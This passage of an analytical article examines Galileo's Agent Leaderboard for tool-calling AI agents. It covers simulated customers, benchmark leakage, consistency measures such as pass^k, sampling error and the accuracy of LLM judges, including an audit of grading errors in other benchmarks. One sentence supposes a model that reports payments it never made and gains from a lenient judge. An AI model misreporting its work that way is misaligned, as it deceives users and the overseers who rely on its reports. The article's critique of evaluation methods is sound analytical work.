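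Bhavsar gave three reasons for inventing everything. Galileo could publish the data without exposing real customers' information. It could set the difficulty and target known weaknesses. And the scenarios could not have been in any model's training data. All three are good reasons, and the first is nearly decisive for banking and healthcare, where real conversations are full of private details.

Simulating the tools makes the test less realistic. Real banking software has outages, old records and badly named fields, while Claude's tools come with tidy descriptions. Bhavsar does not describe the simulation keeping any account records, so if an agent asks for the balance of the wrong account, the model simulating the tool may make up a plausible figure where a bank's system would return an error.

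Simulated customers are the better-studied problem, although the studies used τ-bench, not Galileo's scenarios. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks when the customer was Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% when it was Sonnet 4.5. They then had people play the customer on 18 of the tasks. Simulation had made the hardest tasks look too hard and the moderate ones too easy. With people in the United States, GPT-4o succeeded 31% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five simulated runs, and 39% of the time on tasks it had completed in three of the five.

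A larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and objected less when a conversation went wrong. *UserProxyBench* (2026) includes a simulated customer who gives a phone number before the agent asks, which removes the step the task was meant to test. Galileo's scenarios also depend on missing details, so a simulated customer who volunteers too much would make them easier.

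Every model on the leaderboard was tested with the same simulator, which makes the order of the models more trustworthy than the percentages. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* likewise concludes that simulators are useful for fast, repeatable comparisons, but that claims about real users need tests with people. The order could still be wrong if one model does unusually well with this particular simulator. Galileo's settings list GPT-4.1-mini as the simulator, and that model was also ranked on the leaderboard and is a smaller version of the winner. Seshadri and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as both agent and customer. It completed 67.8% of the tasks, slightly more than with Sonnet 3.7 as the customer but less than with Sonnet 4.5. They suggested that a closer match between the two models may make results more stable, but a test with only one agent cannot show whether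 it also raises scores. Galileo could have checked for such an advantage by repeating some conversations with another company's model as the customer.

There is a similar doubt about Claude, which wrote the tools and then judged how well other models used them. It may interpret its own tool descriptions more easily than another model would, and when a description is ambiguous, it may accept only its own reading. If this favored Claude models, the effect was too small to put one at the top of either ranking.

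### Leakage and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Publishing the dataset could destroy only one of its advantages, its novelty. Galileo put the dataset on Hugging Face, and NVIDIA's toolkit downloads it from there automatically. The models ranked in July 2025 could not have trained on the published scenarios, but later models could have. This should help them less than training on a fixed test would, because a model that has memorized the customer's goals still has to get through a new conversation. Galileo also published the scripts that generate scenarios, so it could replace the old scenarios, although scores on a new set would not be directly comparable with earlier results. Bhavsar promised to add new models every month but did not mention new scenarios.

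His post also responded to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), which criticized Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between models' answers. The paper found that a few developers had privately tested many variants and published only the best score. Meta had tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. It also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, which other developers could have used to improve their own models, and that removing some models had made the rankings less reliable.

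Bhavsar summarized these problems and wrote that Galileo had designed the second version "with these pitfalls in mind". He did not then list safeguards, but parts of the design described elsewhere in the post help. Galileo chose the models and ran the tests itself, using the same scenarios for every model. Everyone can download the same data and code, so no developer has privileged access to them.

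Open data does not, however, stop a developer from privately testing any number of unreleased variants on the published scenarios and releasing the one that scores best. Bhavsar also did not set a rule requiring Galileo to publish every result it obtains or to explain why it removes a model.

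## What the scores say about reliability in production

Before a bank offers an agent to its customers, it needs to know whether the agent can complete a request, complete the same request every time, and do so with the bank's own tools and rules. The scores show how often a model completed an invented request on a single attempt, because in Bhavsar's outline of the program, each model goes through each scenario once. They don't measure whether an agent gets the job done "every time", which Bhavsar described as the aim when he launched the second leaderboard.

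### Succeeding every time

A common measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all k independent attempts. Suppose two agents both average 62% on Action Completion (AC), which was GPT-4.1's winning score. Agent A completes the same 62 of 100 scenarios on every attempt and never completes the other 38. Agent B has a 62% chance of completing each scenario on each attempt.

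| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average on one attempt | 62% | 62% |
| pass^3 | 62% | 24% (0.62^3) |
| pass^8 | 62% | 2% (0.62^8) |

A bank could use agent A by finding out which requests it fails on and sending those to people, but agent B could fail on any request. Telling the two apart requires running each scenario several times. The benchmark CAR-bench runs each task three times and counts it only if the agent solves it every time.

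Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In a 2026 article for Splunk, Bhavsar wrote that accuracy on one attempt often exceeds pass^8 by 30 points or more, and that pass^k predicts what users will experience. That is true for someone who makes the same request every week, but less so for customers who each ask once. If 62% of their requests succeed, 62% of those customers are satisfied, regardless of pass^8.

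Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents that researchers ran repeatedly on two benchmarks. For each task, they scored consistency as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Agent A would score 1 and agent B about 0.06. A consistent agent can still perform badly. The weakest agent in the Princeton table completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for consistency, while one that completed 50.3% scored 0.55.

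In the Princeton tests, accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, but overall reliability improved only a little. That measure combines consistency, robustness and how well agents predict their own failures. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a ranking by pass^k might differ a lot from Galileo's.

### How much of a gap is chance

The scores would have been somewhat different if Galileo had drawn a different set of scenarios. For a completion rate p measured on n scenarios, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). At a completion rate of 62%, that is ±10 points for the 100 scenarios in one industry and ±4 points for all 500. The formula treats each conversation as a pass or a fail, which is roughly how AC works.

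The margin of error on the difference between two models is wider than the margin on a single score. GPT-4.1 beat Kimi K2 by nine points across all industries, where the margin is about ±6, so the lead is probably real. Within one industry the margin is nearly ±14, so a five-point lead in banking alone would mean very little, even if the margins are somewhat narrower because both models faced the same scenarios, as they may be. Galileo promoted the second version of the leaderboard largely on its separate industry results, which chance affects most. Its finding that no model led in every industry could be partly due to chance.

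Some leaderboards show a range alongside each score. Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 40.0% on 30 programming tasks in November 2026, with a range of 24% to 56%. Bhavsar's launch post gives scores without ranges.

### Chatterji's account of evaluation engineering

More scenarios would shrink the sampling error but would do nothing about a judge that makes mistakes. Chatterji talked about this problem at length on Chain of Thought in December 2025. He called his answer evaluation engineering, meaning that a company builds, corrects and runs its automatic graders as a continuing engineering job. It has three steps:

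1. Write the judge. Somebody who knows the business describes a good answer in ordinary language, and software turns the description into a prompt for a large language model. Chatterji put the accuracy of such a judge at about 70% to 75%.
2. Correct it. When the judge gets a case wrong, the expert explains why and the software revises the prompt. A bank's judge may not know, for example, that "CC" means credit card in the bank's records. Chatterji said four or five corrections could bring accuracy to about 95%.
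3. Distil it. The corrected verdicts become training data for a small model that does nothing but this grading job, faster and at much lower cost.

The last step took Galileo several tries. Chatterji said Google's early language model BERT did not generalize well enough, and a Llama model was more accurate but slow and expensive. Galileo then modified its models to output only one or a few tokens, since grading doesn't require paragraphs. According to him, teams that use large models as judges typically grade only about 10% of their traffic because of the cost. With a small model, they can grade all of it and turn the most important checks (he guessed a quarter of them) into guardrails that act while the agent is running.

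He also said that engineers on serious agent projects spend 70% of their time on evaluation. His main example was an unnamed large telecom company. It had been paying about $26 million a year (he later said $25 million) to run GPT-4.1 as a judge, and Galileo's small models cut this to $350,000. The company went from one agent to 47 over eight months.

Chatterji did not give the method or data behind the accuracy figures. Galileo sponsored the podcast, and its host, Conor Bronsdon, had just left the company after a year and a half. Bronsdon, who had co-written the first leaderboard's launch post, did not challenge any of the numbers. Galileo's website advertised similar figures, with 95% average accuracy for customers' graders and small models that cost 98% less than large judges. The telecom company's saving comes to 98.7%, which matches the advertisement but is not independent support for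 it.

The telecom figures are also hard to reconcile. Chatterji said the company handled 8,000 queries a second. That would be about 250 billion queries over a full year, so $26 million spent on judging would come to about a hundredth of a cent per query. At the $1.25 per million tokens he quoted for a GPT-5 judge, that would buy around 80 tokens, too few for most conversations and the judge's instructions. Probably 8,000 was a peak rate, or the $26 million dates from when the company had fewer agents or graded less of its traffic. The saving may still be large, but outsiders can't estimate it from what he said.

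In January 2025 Chatterji forecast a "year of agents". By December he was saying that companies had built many agents in 2025 but had only "a handful" in production, and that 2026 would be the year of agents. He can't have meant "a handful" literally, since one customer had 47. He expected more agents to reach production once companies learned evaluation engineering, but he sells evaluation engineering and so has a commercial interest in that explanation. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 18% were using agents whose work they could not measure, so poor evaluation evidently did not stop them from deploying.

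### What a 70% judge would do to a ranking

Galileo scored both leaderboards with LLM judges, so Chatterji's low opinion of generic judges raises an awkward question about his own company's rankings. Suppose a judge is right with probability a, whether the agent succeeded or failed, and the agent's true completion rate is t. The reported score is then

s = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t).

With a at 0.7, this becomes s = 0.3 + 0.4t. An agent that always failed would score 30%, and a perfect one 70%. Working backwards from the reported AC scores gives these true rates:

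| Judge's accuracy | GPT-4.1 (reported 62%) | Kimi K2 (reported 53%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (reported 38%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 58% | 20% |
| 90% | 65% | 54% | 35% |
| 95% | 63% | 53% | 37% |

The order stays the same in every row, but a judge that is 70% accurate would reduce a true gap of 60 points to 24. The sampling error of ±4 points in the reported score would also become about ±11 in the estimate of the true rate.

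But this kind of judge can't have produced the Tool Selection Quality (TSQ) scores. A judge that is wrong 30% of the time in both directions can give a score of at most 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94%. Either Galileo's tool judge was much more accurate than that, or most of its mistakes were passing bad calls.

The judge may well do better than 70% on the leaderboard. Chatterji blamed the low figure on what a judge doesn't know about a particular company, and Galileo's invented banks have no private abbreviations or unwritten policies. But the AC judge has to check five to eight goals across a long conversation. The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same mistakes about every model. If it tends to count confident confirmations as completed goals, a model that reports payments it never made will gain an unfair advantage over one that reports being stuck.

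The direct way to settle this is to have people grade some of the same conversations. Galileo does not appear to have published such a comparison for TSQ or AC on either leaderboard. The closest evidence is the pair of AUC figures for its tool metrics, which came from unnamed datasets. According to a published summary of *Ranking Agentic LLMs* (2025), a Latent Space podcast interview with Bhavsar, Galileo tested its judges on internal data and refined their prompts. Bhavsar also advised users to check a judge against a small set of human-labeled examples before relying on it.

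Judges can be very accurate when the question is narrow. In *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, GPT-5.4 graded items on a checklist and disagreed with the majority of three human experts on only 2.66% of them. But small errors add up, as they do for agents. A judge that was wrong about 2.66% of goals, independently, would make at least one mistake in about 15% of conversations with six goals (1 − 0.9734^6 ≈ 0.15). Not every mistake would change the final verdict, since a conversation with two unmet goals fails even if the judge misses one.

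### The 2026 audit of tool-calling tests

The best evidence on how often automatic graders are wrong comes from other benchmarks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review the complete traces of 496 tasks from four tests of tool use. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | How it grades | Tasks reviewed | Verdicts the experts rejected |
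|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench Retail | Database check and required phrases | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | Program compares calls and final state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 30.5% |

Replacing the LLM judge with a program evidently doesn't eliminate scoring errors. In one τ²-bench task, a customer canceled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the program checked for "1628", a total that included the canceled flights. In another task, the customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The agent passed because the expected database was also unchanged.

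LiveMCPBench did worst, and much of the reason is its design. For each task, one call to a language model writes the grading criteria and another applies them, so the standards can differ between runs, even for the same work. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the whole benchmark 23 times with the same agent and settings. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Some of that spread came from the agent, which also behaved differently from run to run. Galileo's AC judge should be more consistent because it uses a fixed definition and a written list of goals.

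The audit also has weaknesses. It tested only one agent per benchmark, and the paper promotes a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, for which it reports 95.5% agreement with experts. It also mislabels the flight example as a retail task. The 18.5% figure depends on which benchmarks the team chose and how many tasks it took from each, so it is not an error rate for tool-calling tests in general, let alone for Galileo's.

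It does show how little expert time Galileo would have needed to measure a judge's accuracy. The experts needed 89 hours in all, or about 11 minutes per task. At that pace, reviewing 200 of Galileo's conversations would take about 36 hours, enough to estimate a judge's accuracy to within about four points if it was near 90%.

Sometimes the grader simply fails to run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined two agent programs on the airline tasks of τ-bench, as run by Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The benchmark graded 98% of one program's conversations but only 51% of the other's, because the second program often exited without the signal that starts the grading. Grading the missing conversations afterwards raised its accuracy from 30% to 43% on the 41 affected tasks and closed the gap between the two. (Gemini 2.0 Flash's 28% on airline tasks comes from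 the same leaderboard, and would be too low if the model ran under the faulty program.)

### A company's own tasks

Bhavsar used the audit's figures in his Splunk article and advised readers to treat models a few points apart on a leaderboard as indistinguishable. He recommended that companies use benchmarks to shortlist models, then test their own agents on their own tasks, because no public benchmark will reveal, for example, that a company's refund tool cuts off long order numbers.

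He thought that checking whether an agent "did pick a reasonable tool" was far less useful than checking a business rule, such as whether it looked at the inventory before promising a delivery date. The first check is close to what TSQ measures. Bhavsar had built two leaderboards on TSQ, but the article mentions neither. It does recommend Splunk's product, which includes TSQ, AC and a feature that tests traces against rules the customer writes. The advice is still sound, and it follows from Chatterji's example of the bank's abbreviations, because if judges fail for lack of local knowledge, a public ranking can't supply it.

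The article also describes how tool-calling tests have changed since Galileo's rankings. On BFCL v4, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 89% on single-turn calls but 68% on multi-turn conversations. Leading models passed 85% on τ²-bench. Its successor, τ³-bench, added banking tasks that draw on about 700 documents, and leading models scored 45% to 55% on those. Newer models still fail most tasks on some tests of office work. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* ranks Gemini 4 Argon first on WorkplaceAgents with 21.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 first on Agents' Last Exam with 38.2%. Snorkel selected these tests because they are hard, so the scores are a poor guide to how often the same models would get a bank balance right.

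### Reception and present status

The leaderboard attracted modest attention. eDiscovery Today and ZDNet covered the first version, mostly repeating Galileo's results. The launch post by Bhavsar and Bronsdon earned one point on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. The Latent Space interview had about 2,000 views, and 67 people attended Galileo's *Behind the Benchmarks*, a livestream about the second version.

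Developers made some use of the material. NVIDIA's toolkit supports the second dataset, and LlamaIndex ran 30 examples from the first through two Gemini models, using its own graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for choosing the right tool and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.93, a difference of one example. They scored only 0.31 and 0.36 for argument values, a weakness that a tool-selection score alone might not show. Khouja, in *lingoly-too*, copied Galileo's leaderboard page to display another benchmark's results.

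Academic researchers seem to have rarely cited or criticized Galileo's Agent Leaderboard. Vaghasiya and colleagues neither audited it nor cited it. The lack of published criticism therefore shows mainly that few people have examined the leaderboard.

Galileo promised monthly updates for both versions. The first grew from 17 models to more than 30 in five months. There is less evidence of updates to the second. In March 2026 the front page of Galileo's code repository still gave the results of July 17, 2025, but the live ranking was on a separate page, which Galileo could have updated without changing the repository. Galileo's website still listed the leaderboard in April 2026, the month Cisco announced the purchase. There is no clear sign that Cisco has continued the leaderboard.

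Chatterji is now a product leader at Cisco. His one post on Splunk's blog is about AI budgets. According to its title, companies should budget for outcomes instead of tokens.
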